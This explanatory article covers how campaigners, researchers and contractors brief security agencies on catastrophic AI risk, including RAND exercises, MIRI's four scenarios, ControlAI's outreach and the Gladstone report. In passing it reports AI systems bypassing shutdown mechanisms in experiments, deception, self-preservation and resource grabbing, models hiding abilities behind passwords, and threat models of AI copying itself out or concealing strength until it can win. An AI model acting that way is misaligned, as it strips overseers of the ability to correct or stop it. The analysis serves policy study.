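# Briefing national security agencies on catastrophic AI risk

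## What the briefings are and what they warn of

A briefing on catastrophic AI risk is a presentation, usually closed, on how very capable AI could cause mass death or escape human control. Campaigners, researchers, AI companies and government scientists give them to security agencies, meaning defence, intelligence and foreign-affairs bodies and the staff who coordinate them for a head of government. Some briefers want a worldwide ban on the most advanced systems, while others would be satisfied if the government had a plan for these risks.

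The best-documented sessions are rehearsals. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran four times from spring 2025. Ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a cyberattack that has hijacked vehicles, drones and robots and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who did it. A week later in the game, the expert attributes the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, which are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories.

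RAND invited serving officials from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies, and former deputy secretaries also took part. Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 seats across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest. The exercise is part of a larger series. Girven, of RAND, counted 52 sessions in about a year, based on nine scenarios.

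The players' advice depended on who had attacked. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was rogue AI, they wanted to get China's help quickly to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both.

### Misuse, war and loss of control

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to an earlier stage, at which AI roughly matches people across a broad range of mental skills. About 80 officials and experts discussed AGI in the US Capitol in September 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), speakers offered several definitions and broadly agreed that confusion over the term makes risk harder for policymakers to assess.

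Loss of control is a state in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) uses a very similar definition and calls the state hypothetical. Under this definition, a chatbot that ignores an instruction is not out of control so long as an engineer can switch it off. Other definitions differ, so officials may hear the phrase used for quite different things in different meetings. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing group Apollo Research, treat loss of control as a matter of degree, and a US Senate bill of September 2025 includes behaviour as simple as acting contrary to human instruction.

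Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. It includes misuse, in which AI gives someone with a harmful aim the skill to carry it out, as when a terrorist gets help with a biological weapon. It also includes war between states, which AI could make more likely by unsettling the balance of power or shortening the time for decisions. Loss of control can happen without a hostile human. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a document for an exercise that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted, lists these dangers separately, alongside slower ones such as the gradual displacement of people from decision making.

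Separating these dangers matters in practice because a remedy for one can worsen another. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, makes this point to a security audience in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*. He warns that a government that races to build AGI before its adversaries makes rogue AI more likely, because developers take less care when they hurry.

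### The argument and the doubts about it

Briefers usually start with how fast AI could advance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that now campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, wrote the *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*. Its staff would not be surprised to see superintelligence in two or five years, and would be surprised if it took more than twenty. Bengio explains how progress could suddenly quicken. Training a model takes tens of thousands of chips, and once training ends, a developer can use that many chips to run the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated workers. If the model is as good at AI research as a laboratory's best people, the research workforce grows by orders of magnitude, and the step from AGI to superintelligence might then take between a few months and a few years. Bengio, writing on evidence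 from late 2024, allowed that obstacles could delay all this by decades.

At the Capitol forum, some participants pointed out that AGI forecasts have a poor record, and others considered the idea too distant or too incoherent to deserve officials' time. The claim that AGI is too distant has since become harder to defend. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that they were progressing far faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies have not broken it, but they think they plausibly could with enough computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced that their researchers independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, though no immediate threat. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in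 November that some experts expect superintelligence as early as 2027, but this is still a forecast. The mathematical weaknesses have already been found, although they are evidence about what AI can do rather than whether people can control it.

The next part of the argument is that developers may be unable to control these systems. They build a modern AI system with an automated process that adjusts a huge set of numbers until the outputs improve, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. MIRI argues that nobody can tell from those numbers why the system makes a given choice, let alone give a superintelligence goals of the developer's choosing. Bengio adds that even innocent goals could lead to trouble, because an agent with almost any long-term aim does better if it keeps running. A tendency to resist shutdown could therefore emerge without anyone intending it.

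There is some evidence for this. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly propose seven warning signs, including deception, self-preservation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and find that each has already appeared in experiments, academic research or products in use. In some cases, systems got round a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. But a system that gets round a shutdown script in a controlled test is very different from one that nobody can stop. The researchers' scale of warning levels reflects this difference, with signs seen only in research at level 1 and a fundamental breakdown of control at level 5.

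Developers who know all this are said to carry on because each company, and each state, fears that if it slows down the others will not. Panellists at the Capitol forum accepted that American strategy cannot ignore China but warned against picturing a symmetrical race to AGI. They said American firms often emphasise frontier breakthroughs, while Chinese policy gives more weight to spreading AI through existing industries. If they are right, part of the pressure to hurry comes from misreading the other side.

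The last step is that a failure might be permanent, and the briefers disagree about how it would happen. MIRI expects a superintelligent opponent to hide its strength until it can win outright, which would leave no warning and no second attempt. Bengio describes an AI that copies itself to insecure computers around the world so that nobody can turn it off. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly think loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually. If it does, agencies can watch for signs and intervene, and an office that does so is worth funding. If MIRI is right, watching is close to useless and governments have to stop development beforehand. MIRI therefore asks for a global ban and, until the political will for one exists, for the means to impose it. In the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security practitioners,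 two senior figures write that those closest to the technology cannot agree whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered.

Nobody has a well-founded probability for any of this, so briefers tend to argue from how much is at stake. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly hold that even a five percent chance of the worst case should make the subject a national security priority. Bengio cites a survey of nearly 3,000 researchers who had published machine-learning papers, in which the share who put the risk of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or higher ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%. The survey measures opinion, and people who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting it. Biddle (2026) objects in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that imaginary doomsdays have distracted the technology world from a real danger that arose between nuclear powers. This objection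 has some force against briefers who mention only rogue superintelligence, but less against those who present war as a danger in its own right.

### Who briefs, and whom

Campaign groups such as MIRI and the Future of Life Institute want a particular policy adopted and generally say so. Contractors and think tanks sell or offer analysis. Gladstone AI, the contractor behind *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), is in this second group, as are RAND, the Federation of American Scientists, and the Institute for Security and Technology, where Tkeshelashvili and Verma work. Funding ties make the two groups harder to separate. The Future of Life Institute paid for the Capitol forum, supported the survey of practitioners, and partnered with the Federation of American Scientists on its written briefing for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). RAND's exercises drew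 on gifts from donors who also fund AI safety work, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. These ties don't make the analysis wrong, but when three organisations give an official the same warning, they may not have reached it independently.

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, know things that outsiders don't, including what their unreleased systems can do. They also have products to sell and an interest in avoiding or shaping regulation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the world is "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than it was in 2023. Listeners can reasonably take that as candour from someone who has seen the evidence, or wonder why his company keeps building AI.

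Government testers can check some of what the labs tell officials. The main one in the United States is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and now also goes by a longer name that includes "Super Intelligence". The testers' independence is not guaranteed either. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

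Audiences want different things from a briefing. Defence officials plan for attacks and buy weapons, so they will ask what an adversary could do with an AI system and whether their own would fail in use. Intelligence officials collect information and issue warnings, so they need signs to watch for. Diplomats need to know what other governments believe and might agree to. A briefing that ends with a proposed treaty gives diplomats something to work on but may offer weapons planners very little.

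Such a talk is a briefing because it is meant to inform a judgement or decision that the listener already has authority to make. A lobbyist wants legislators to vote for or against a law, and a public campaign tries to persuade voters to press politicians. An agency official can often act without a vote or public pressure, for example by ordering an assessment or adding a question to a list of intelligence priorities. Only the legislature can usually create a new power or budget.

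In practice the boundaries are not strict. MIRI publishes the text of its briefings, and the Capitol forum brought together two members of Congress and security experts. Agencies also give briefings as well as receive them. In July 2023, defence, intelligence and White House officials gave about 70 senators a classified briefing on AI, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*.

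### How a warning travels

In the United States, a warning that starts with a desk officer, the official who handles a subject day to day, passes through several levels before it reaches the president. The desk officer writes it up for a superior. If the department takes it seriously and the matter touches other departments, it goes to an interagency committee of mid-level officials (the committee's name changes between administrations), and then to the Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials of each department. It goes next to the Principals Committee, whose members, as in RAND's exercise, discuss courses of action that their staffs have prepared and recommend one to the president. The president may decide alone or in a full meeting of the National Security Council. At each stage, someone can judge that the matter is premature or belongs to another office.

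Some existing and proposed routes to government officials are more direct. The heads of several AI companies bypassed every committee when they had lunch with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*). The think tank IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, is building a system for labs to send the government early warnings (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

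Britain has a similar reporting structure. The Ministry of Defence, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and the intelligence agencies report through the Cabinet Office, where the National Security Adviser sits, to a National Security Council under the prime minister. The AI Security Institute tests AI for the government. In Canada, the National Security and Intelligence Advisor sits in the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet. National Defence, Global Affairs Canada and the two main intelligence agencies, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and the Communications Security Establishment, report on their own subjects.

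### The limits of the public record

By VandeHei's account, the labs' talks with the government about encryption began in the summer of 2026 and stayed secret for months. The companies warned CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. The Trump administration asked the labs to pause that line of work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The companies were warning about capability and misuse, and they had technical results. Their case is therefore a poor guide to how officials receive a warning about loss of control from an outside group with an argument and some experiments.

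Even less is publicly known about other cases. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration and the companies were working on secret safety measures. The public version of Gladstone AI's 2025 report has passages blacked out. The Capitol forum met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people share what was said but not who said it, and RAND published its players' views in aggregate.

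Much of the public information about these briefings comes from the briefers, who choose what to publish and have some reason to describe their audience as attentive. Meetings that produced no result rarely leave a public record. Outsiders mostly cannot tell how many briefings took place, what the officials already knew from classified sources, or whether anyone changed their mind. Even when an agency acts soon after a warning, the timing alone does not prove that the briefing caused the action.

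## Why security and foreign-affairs agencies are chosen

A group with only a handful of staff that wants governments to act on catastrophic AI risk must decide whom to approach first. Some groups start with legislators and the public. Others start with security agencies, betting on powers and skills that these agencies already have and that a new regulator would need years to acquire.

### What the agencies have

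A government thinking of slowing its own AI companies will want to know how close the foreign ones are. It can't count on those companies to say, but intelligence agencies can try to find out. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, list methods they think best suit people inside the US government. Besides spies and intercepted messages, these include tracking data centres and chip factories, checking power grids for signs of a large training run, and noticing when leading researchers stop publishing. The results would help a president decide whether the US could pause without being overtaken. American companies could stop while diplomats negotiate if their lead were long, but China would have to stop at the same time if it were short.

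Secret testing would help governments recognise a dangerous system early enough to act. A developer can make a model look weaker than it is, for instance by locking its full abilities behind a password. Barnett and Scher therefore want agencies to obtain foreign models, by espionage if necessary, and examine them in a data centre with top-level security. CAISI, a civilian body, also tests models, but a civilian tester depends on somebody else to obtain a foreign model that its developer has not released.

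Export controls on advanced chips are meant to limit how many actors can obtain dangerous AI and how many places inspectors would one day have to watch. Security agencies influence these controls but do not run them. In the United States, the Commerce Department is in charge, the defence, state and energy departments help review licence applications, and intelligence agencies can look for smuggling routes. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025), a Future of Life Institute submission, proposes extending the controls to the most dangerous AI models. An expert body would decide which models qualify, partly using threat assessments from the intelligence agencies.

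Career staff matter because a halt to AI development might have to last for decades. Many analysts, diplomats and planners stay after presidents and ministers leave, and they remember why a rule exists. They can't guarantee that a policy will last, though. Expert staff could not stop President Trump from taking the United States out of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Barnett and Scher think a halt would have to be sturdier than that deal.

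Unlike most other parts of government, security agencies also plan for events that will probably never happen, such as a nuclear attack. This planning would be useful in the first hours after an AI system copied itself out of its developer's computers. Barnett and Scher suggest that lessons from computer worms might apply. They ask how to build circuit breakers into power grids, stock markets and software so that one failure doesn't set off others, and whether there is more than one independent way to switch off a data centre. They also propose joint exercises between countries' cyber and military bodies.

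A plan of this kind needs someone with the authority to use it. The head of government would probably decide whether to stop a company's training run or call a foreign leader about one. Senior security officials see the head of government regularly, and can settle in advance what he or she is allowed to do. One question on the agenda is whether a US president would have the legal power to halt AI development tomorrow.

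Foreign ministries negotiate treaties, and defence and intelligence staff help check that other countries keep them. MIRI believes that no country can remove the danger alone, and has drafted a treaty. Barnett and Scher would have government work out how to respond to a suspected violation and which back-channels could calm a crisis. If countries agreed to put monitoring devices in chips, government engineers would have to test them, because each side would suspect the other of hiding a back door.

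Some of what security and foreign-affairs agencies offer is available elsewhere. Academics can design a treaty, and RAND already runs disaster exercises. But nobody outside government can lawfully steal a foreign model or open an official back-channel to Beijing, so the case for briefing these agencies is strongest when a plan depends on secret information or on dealing with other states.

### MIRI's four scenarios

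Barnett and Scher addressed their May 2025 research agenda to the US national security community as well as to researchers. It groups about 400 questions under four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI.

Barnett and Scher favour the scenario called Off Switch and Halt. An Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. Governments would build it first and use it later. Emergency measures would deal with any immediate threat, such as an escaped AI. A pause of months or years would then give governments time to set up a moratorium lasting years or decades, which would end only when there was good reason to think that development could resume without catastrophe. For now, Barnett and Scher mainly ask governments to preserve the option of halting, which an official can support without believing that AI will kill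 everyone. They admit that history offers no perfect parallel. Countries have banned biological weapons and phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, but restricted technologies often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful to armies and businesses right up to the point where development would have to stop.

In the US National Project, the American government takes increasing control of AI development and races to superintelligence, hoping for a military advantage large enough to impose rules on every other country. Barnett and Scher consider this both likely and reckless, and they list seven ways it could fail. China could overtake the United States, terrorists could get hold of the technology, or a rival could start a war to stop the project. Progress could stall, or the systems could turn out to have goals of their own. Even obedient systems might not overcome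 a rival's nuclear deterrent, and someone in charge could use the AI to seize power.

Light-Touch is roughly the world of 2025, in which companies run AI development and the government at most helps them with security. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how this could stay stable. They expect foreign states to steal the best models, and they expect governments to step in once AI matters enough for military and economic power. The forecast about government has held up well so far. In 2026 the Trump administration was asking frontier labs to pause research that might help break encryption.

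Under Threat of Sabotage, great powers keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far. Each state must be able to see what its rivals are building and disrupt it before they gain a decisive advantage. Security at AI projects must therefore keep terrorists out while still letting foreign intelligence services in. The arrangement is easier to imagine while frontier training requires many thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. It could break down if that changed.

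Barnett and Scher rate the four scenarios as follows, where lock-in means that harmful values or a stable dictatorship become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

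The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they seem to assume that the halt works. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but this does not seem to raise any of the risks in the top row. A halt that a major power signed and secretly broke would deserve a higher risk rating than "low" for war and loss of control. A reader who thinks a verified halt is very unlikely could therefore agree with most of their descriptions and still work on making another scenario safer. Barnett and Scher endorse only the halt, but they also include questions for that purpose.

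The national security community is asked to help answer the research questions, build the capacity to halt dangerous AI work and prepare for international agreements. Much of this would be useful in several scenarios, which makes it easier to persuade agencies to do it but also lets them take the advice and ignore the conclusion. Better knowledge of Chinese projects, tighter export controls and stronger protection against theft would help to enforce a halt, but they would equally help the United States win a race.

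### An office in the National Security Council

The Future of Life Institute had made a smaller request in March 2025, when the White House was collecting proposals for its AI Action Plan. Van Beek, who wrote the submission, had advised Senator John Thune for 20 years and had worked on intelligence and nuclear weapons issues. He recommended regular contact with AI labs, more expertise inside government and "potentially" an office within the National Security Council to track superintelligent AI. The intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, civilian agencies and industry would coordinate on alerts and emergency responses. He presented these measures as a way to protect the presidency from losing power to an uncontrolled AI or a rival authority, an argument well suited to a president's staff.

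An office there could warn the president without going through a department. It would have less of the permanence that makes career staff attractive, because presidents reorganise the council's staff as they please. Van Beek specifies no budget, staff numbers or powers for it. An office that maintains awareness can tell the president that a system is out of control, but somebody else has to stop it. Van Beek makes separate requests for that, including a moratorium on AI that might escape human control and a compulsory off-switch in every advanced system. This off-switch would shut down one AI system when it behaves dangerously, which is much more modest than the worldwide Off Switch that MIRI's researchers have in mind.

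### Starting with legislators and the public

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a global prohibition on superintelligence, mostly works through legislatures. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, its strategy, is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform everyone relevant in the democratic process and persuade them to take a public position. The policies include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, limits on AI that can automate AI research or hacking, and licences for advanced development. Individual countries would adopt them first and then build pressure for a treaty. The plan's audience includes the executive branch and the civil service, but most of ControlAI's reported meetings have been with legislators and their staff.

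Andrea (2026), of ControlAI, reports that the group briefed over 200 parliamentarians between December 2024 and January 2026, with a team of fewer than 15 people. By March 2026 the count had reached 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. ControlAI's website, *Superintelligent AI*, gives a later total of more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany.

These figures count meetings, and a meeting with a congressional office may involve only staff. lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress by about May 2026, and that its other congressional briefings were for staff from over 90 offices. By 5 May, 125 British legislators had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 of them at Westminster and the others in the devolved legislatures. Nearly half of the politicians who had not supported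 the campaign before a meeting later signed. That is a high rate for such an unfamiliar subject, although politicians who accept a meeting are probably more receptive than those who ignore the email. lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare the conflict of interest.

The British statement also calls for less than ControlAI wants. Signatories agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The text does not mention a ban, so it is not evidence that all 125 signatories support one.

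British policy has changed much less than one might expect from these numbers. In March 2026, MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September the government rejected the idea of an emergency "kill switch", arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, relaying a BBC report). The same month, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill banning superintelligence and to pursue an international agreement. The government declined to back the bill (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

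On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that countries must agree on a principle that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May, but it is unknown whether this influenced the speech. In September, US lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level AI department (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The bill has not become law.

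Signatures can lead to legislation. lgonza draws a comparison with Friends of the Earth's campaign for a British climate law, which 412 MPs signed up to support. The Climate Change Act passed three and a half years after the campaign's launch. But climate change was already widely accepted as a problem, over 100 organisations joined the coalition, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. Parliamentary support can also disappear quickly. The Conservative Environment Network, a caucus of Conservative MPs, had more than 130 members at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election.

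For a small campaign, a major advantage of approaching legislators is that they are easier to meet. lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The count covers ministers rather than intelligence or defence officials, so it is weak evidence about access to the agencies. But it suggests that a group that bypasses parliament to reach the executive will find that AI companies already have access there.

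### Whether agencies can move first

The strongest objection to starting with agencies is that they serve elected leaders. An official may be able to order an assessment without a vote but cannot outlaw superintelligence, and in the United States a formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Barnett and Scher regard support from key decision makers as the hardest part of building an Off Switch.

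A second, more worrying objection is that a convincing briefing could feed the race to superintelligence that it was meant to stop. Security agencies exist to give their country an advantage over its rivals, so if they hear that superintelligence would decide the balance of power, they may conclude that their own side must have it first. Legislators can reach the same conclusion. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The risk would therefore remain if briefers avoided the agencies, though doing so may keep the warning from the people best equipped to run such a programme.

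Defenders of the agency route can reply that the two approaches complement each other, and the main campaign groups already act as if they do. MIRI's 2024 communications strategy names policymakers and their staff as the main audience. MIRI also hopes to reach their advisers, particularly those with national security experience, and the general public, because elected politicians want to please voters. It worries that ordinary legislative bargaining will weaken strong proposals into ineffective compromises, so it wants politicians and the people they trust to understand the danger for themselves. Andrea likewise expects treaties to come from informed governments backed by public demand.

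American lobbying records suggest the same division of labour. The *Lobbying Report* (2026), a disclosure that a lobbying firm filed in April, lists uncontrolled superintelligence, emergency preparedness, the monitoring of foreign AGI projects and money for CAISI among its subjects. Agencies would do most of this work, but the lobbyists reported contacting only the Senate and the House. The disclosure rules mainly cover contacts with senior officials, so meetings with junior staff might not appear. Still, lobbying Congress makes sense for anyone who wants an agency to have a new task and the budget for it.

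Legislators also need the agencies because backbench MPs cannot negotiate agreements with other countries. The British government objected to a kill switch on the grounds that a national shutdown is pointless while the same model runs abroad. If so, the remedy is an international agreement. The objection is weaker in the United States, where companies do most of the frontier development and a domestic halt could gain some time.

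These considerations don't settle how a group with three people in London or one in Ottawa should divide its time between diplomats and parliament. That depends partly on how much warning there will be. If governments have several years, a campaign can build a majority for new laws and let the agencies carry them out. If the first clear sign is an AI system already loose on the world's networks, officials will have to use whatever plans and legal powers they already have.

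## How a warning finds a responsible office

An emergency plan needs a responsible office, which is a unit with the mandate, budget and staff to handle a given risk. For older dangers, that office is usually easy to identify. An official who hears that a country is buying parts for nerve gas, for example, knows whom to call. In 2021, two brothers with a warning about AI found that nobody in the US government seemed to know who was responsible for handling it.

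Jeremie and Edouard Harris were running an AI start-up in 2020 when OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The model convinced them that AI would keep improving as developers made it larger. They told VentureBeat that they left their company and spent about a year researching the risks and briefing senior defence and security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain. They founded Gladstone AI with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. The contractor later wrote *America's Superintelligence Project*.

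TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* gives the brothers' account of these early meetings. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said that dealing with them was the job of another team or department. Lack of access does not seem to have been the problem, since Jeremie Harris says in GZERO's interview *Avoiding extinction* that the brothers' audiences ranged from cabinet secretaries to working-level staff.

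Each of these referrals may have been sensible. An office's mandate determines what it can spend money and staff time on. An official who takes up a subject outside that mandate has to pull people off assigned work and may clash with another office that considers the subject its own. Agreeing with the visitor and suggesting someone else avoids both problems. If every office does this, a warning can circulate for years among people who all believe it, without any of them acting on it.

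The account of the officials' agreement comes from the people who briefed them, so some of the officials may have been declining politely. The difference matters to a briefer, who needs to find the right office if an official was persuaded, but needs better evidence if not. A press release from Gladstone AI offers some support for the view that the officials did agree. In it, Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, credits the firm with preparing the department's leaders for generative AI well before ChatGPT. But a different department eventually paid for a study.

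### Why the nonproliferation bureau could act

In late 2021, the Harrises reached the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation. Jeremie Harris says they "happened upon" the team there, so luck probably played a part. After he and Beall briefed the bureau, it invited proposals for a study. Its notice, posted on 26 October 2022, offered a single award of $250,000, according to HigherGov's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022). The date, amount and bureau match the award that TIME says Gladstone won. Applications closed on 28 November, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the public excitement that followed did not prompt the notice.

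The bureau's mandate was already broad enough to include AI. Kang (2024), who was then running the bureau, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Assistant Secretary C.S. Eliot Kang* that its mission was to prevent, disrupt and reverse the spread of weapons of mass destruction, certain conventional weapons and "related dual-use technologies". Dual-use technologies have both civilian and military applications. An AI model that helps chemists find medicines, and could help someone else find a poison, fits this description.

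Teams in the bureau also had authority to work across departments on risks from emerging technologies, so they could invite another department to a meeting when other offices could only suggest contacting it. The bureau's staff were used to chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, which are rare, potentially irreversible and partly controllable through equipment and materials, to which advanced chips could plausibly be added. The bureau could also draw on the Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, which paid for the study.

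Loss of control fit less easily into the bureau's work. Nonproliferation officials try to keep dangerous things out of the wrong hands, but an AI system could escape from the American company that built it without anyone else acquiring it. beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* reproduces a passage in which Gladstone described the commission as an assessment of "proliferation and security risk" from both weaponised and misaligned AI. Gladstone eventually argued that the spread of advanced AI makes both dangers worse. This is reasonable, since more developers means more chances for an accident, but it makes loss of control secondary to proliferation, which the bureau already worked on.

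Even within the State Department, more than one office was responsible for AI risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability* describes a sister bureau with its own office for the national security implications of AI.

### What Gladstone recommended

Gladstone spent thirteen months on the study and spoke to more than 200 people in governments, AI labs, cloud companies and research organisations. It also held workshops where specialists on weapons of mass destruction, from several parts of the US government, tried to find faults in its analysis and recommendations. It delivered its 247-page report to the State Department on 26 February 2024, and the report became public on 11 March.

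In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) divide the danger into loss of control and weaponisation. Weaponisation covers the use of AI to design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, as well as new weapons such as robot swarms. They argue that competition between the labs makes both dangers worse.

The most radical proposal is a legal ceiling on training compute, the amount of computing power a developer uses to train a model. Congress would make it a crime to exceed the ceiling, and a new federal agency would set it, perhaps just above the level used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The agency could raise it as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models turned out to have dangerous abilities. Companies would also need a licence to train or release a model above a second, lower threshold.

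To choose such limits, Harris and colleagues propose using the AI breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system as good as the current best. Nuclear analysts use a similar measure for the time a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. In an example from Harris and colleagues, regulators aim to make training an equivalent of GPT-4 take at least 18 months, even under worst-case assumptions. The right number depends on how long the government needs to respond. If its contingency plans take a year to carry out and a rival or terrorist group can catch up in six months, the government has too little time.

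The other main proposals concern the spread of models and chips. TIME reports that Gladstone wanted the government to "urgently" consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison sentences for violations. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and modify it. Gladstone also recommended tighter controls on making and exporting AI chips. Export licences might require each chip to contain technology that reveals whether someone is using it for a large training run.

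Several of the less dramatic proposals would have assigned responsibility for AI risk. An AI Observatory would track AI development for the whole government, and a task force drawn from several departments would oversee the first safety rules. Officials would agree in advance on the signs of an approaching AI incident and write plans for responding to one. Later, an international agency would check that countries complied with agreed safeguards.

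The bureau that commissioned this plan could carry out very little of it. Only Congress could create a regulator or a new crime, and the Commerce Department runs chip export controls. The bureau could have argued for the plan and taken up some of the diplomacy, but it would have had to send most of the recommendations to other parts of government. Some of the offices the plan needed did not exist.

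### Objections to the plan

A disclaimer on the report's first page attributes the views to its authors, not to the State Department or the US government. Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* reports that a department official repeated this to CNN while confirming that the department had commissioned the work. A White House spokesperson responded by praising President Biden's existing executive order on AI. Such disclaimers are routine, and this one is not evidence that officials disliked the report, but it let the department pay for the plan without taking a position on it.

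Gregory Allen, who directed AI work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, responded to a summary of the compute ceiling by telling TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt it. Existing policy used computing thresholds to decide which companies had to report more to the government, and he did not expect officials to turn those thresholds into prohibitions without some outside shock. He had some sympathy for the worry about published weights, but asked whether a ban would simply move open-source developers to Europe.

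Edouard Harris replied that Gladstone had spent a long time looking for an alternative to restricting publication. Users can cheaply strip the safety features from a model once they have its weights, and the developer can't take the weights back. This explains why someone might want a ban, but it doesn't answer Allen's question about Europe. Gladstone's answer has to be the international part of the plan, which would come last and depend on other governments.

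Gladstone also conceded that too much regulation could strengthen foreign chipmakers and cause the United States to lose its influence over the supply chain. It acknowledged that better algorithms could let developers build dangerous models with much less computing power, eventually making limits on computing ineffective. A regulator might then try to block publication of research that makes training more efficient, although Gladstone accepted that this could harm American companies and be unworkable.

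Other critics thought the evidence was too thin. Gladstone had asked experts at frontier labs for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. In its report, Gladstone called the estimates informal and probably biased. Harris later said that only five to ten people had answered (Krietzberg, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*). The year passed without such an incident, but this does not refute the estimates, since even the highest made an incident unlikely. Still, so few answers from unnamed people are a weak basis for policy.

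Krietzberg also objects that the case for loss of control depends on AGI, which did not exist and which many experts thought might never exist. Gladstone acknowledged that it had no direct evidence of whether a future AGI would behave dangerously or safely, and relied on theory and experiments with weaker systems. Researchers have since reported more such experiments, including some in which AI systems bypassed a shutdown mechanism, so the case is stronger now than when the State Department received the report. David Bader, a data scientist whom Krietzberg interviewed, found a lot of hype in the report but liked much of the plan, especially its proposals for securing the AI supply chain. He doubted that any regulation could bring AI under control.

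Gladstone also had a commercial interest in one of its recommendations. It sold AI briefings to government employees, and it advised the government to invest heavily in educating officials about AI.

### The decision that the study was for

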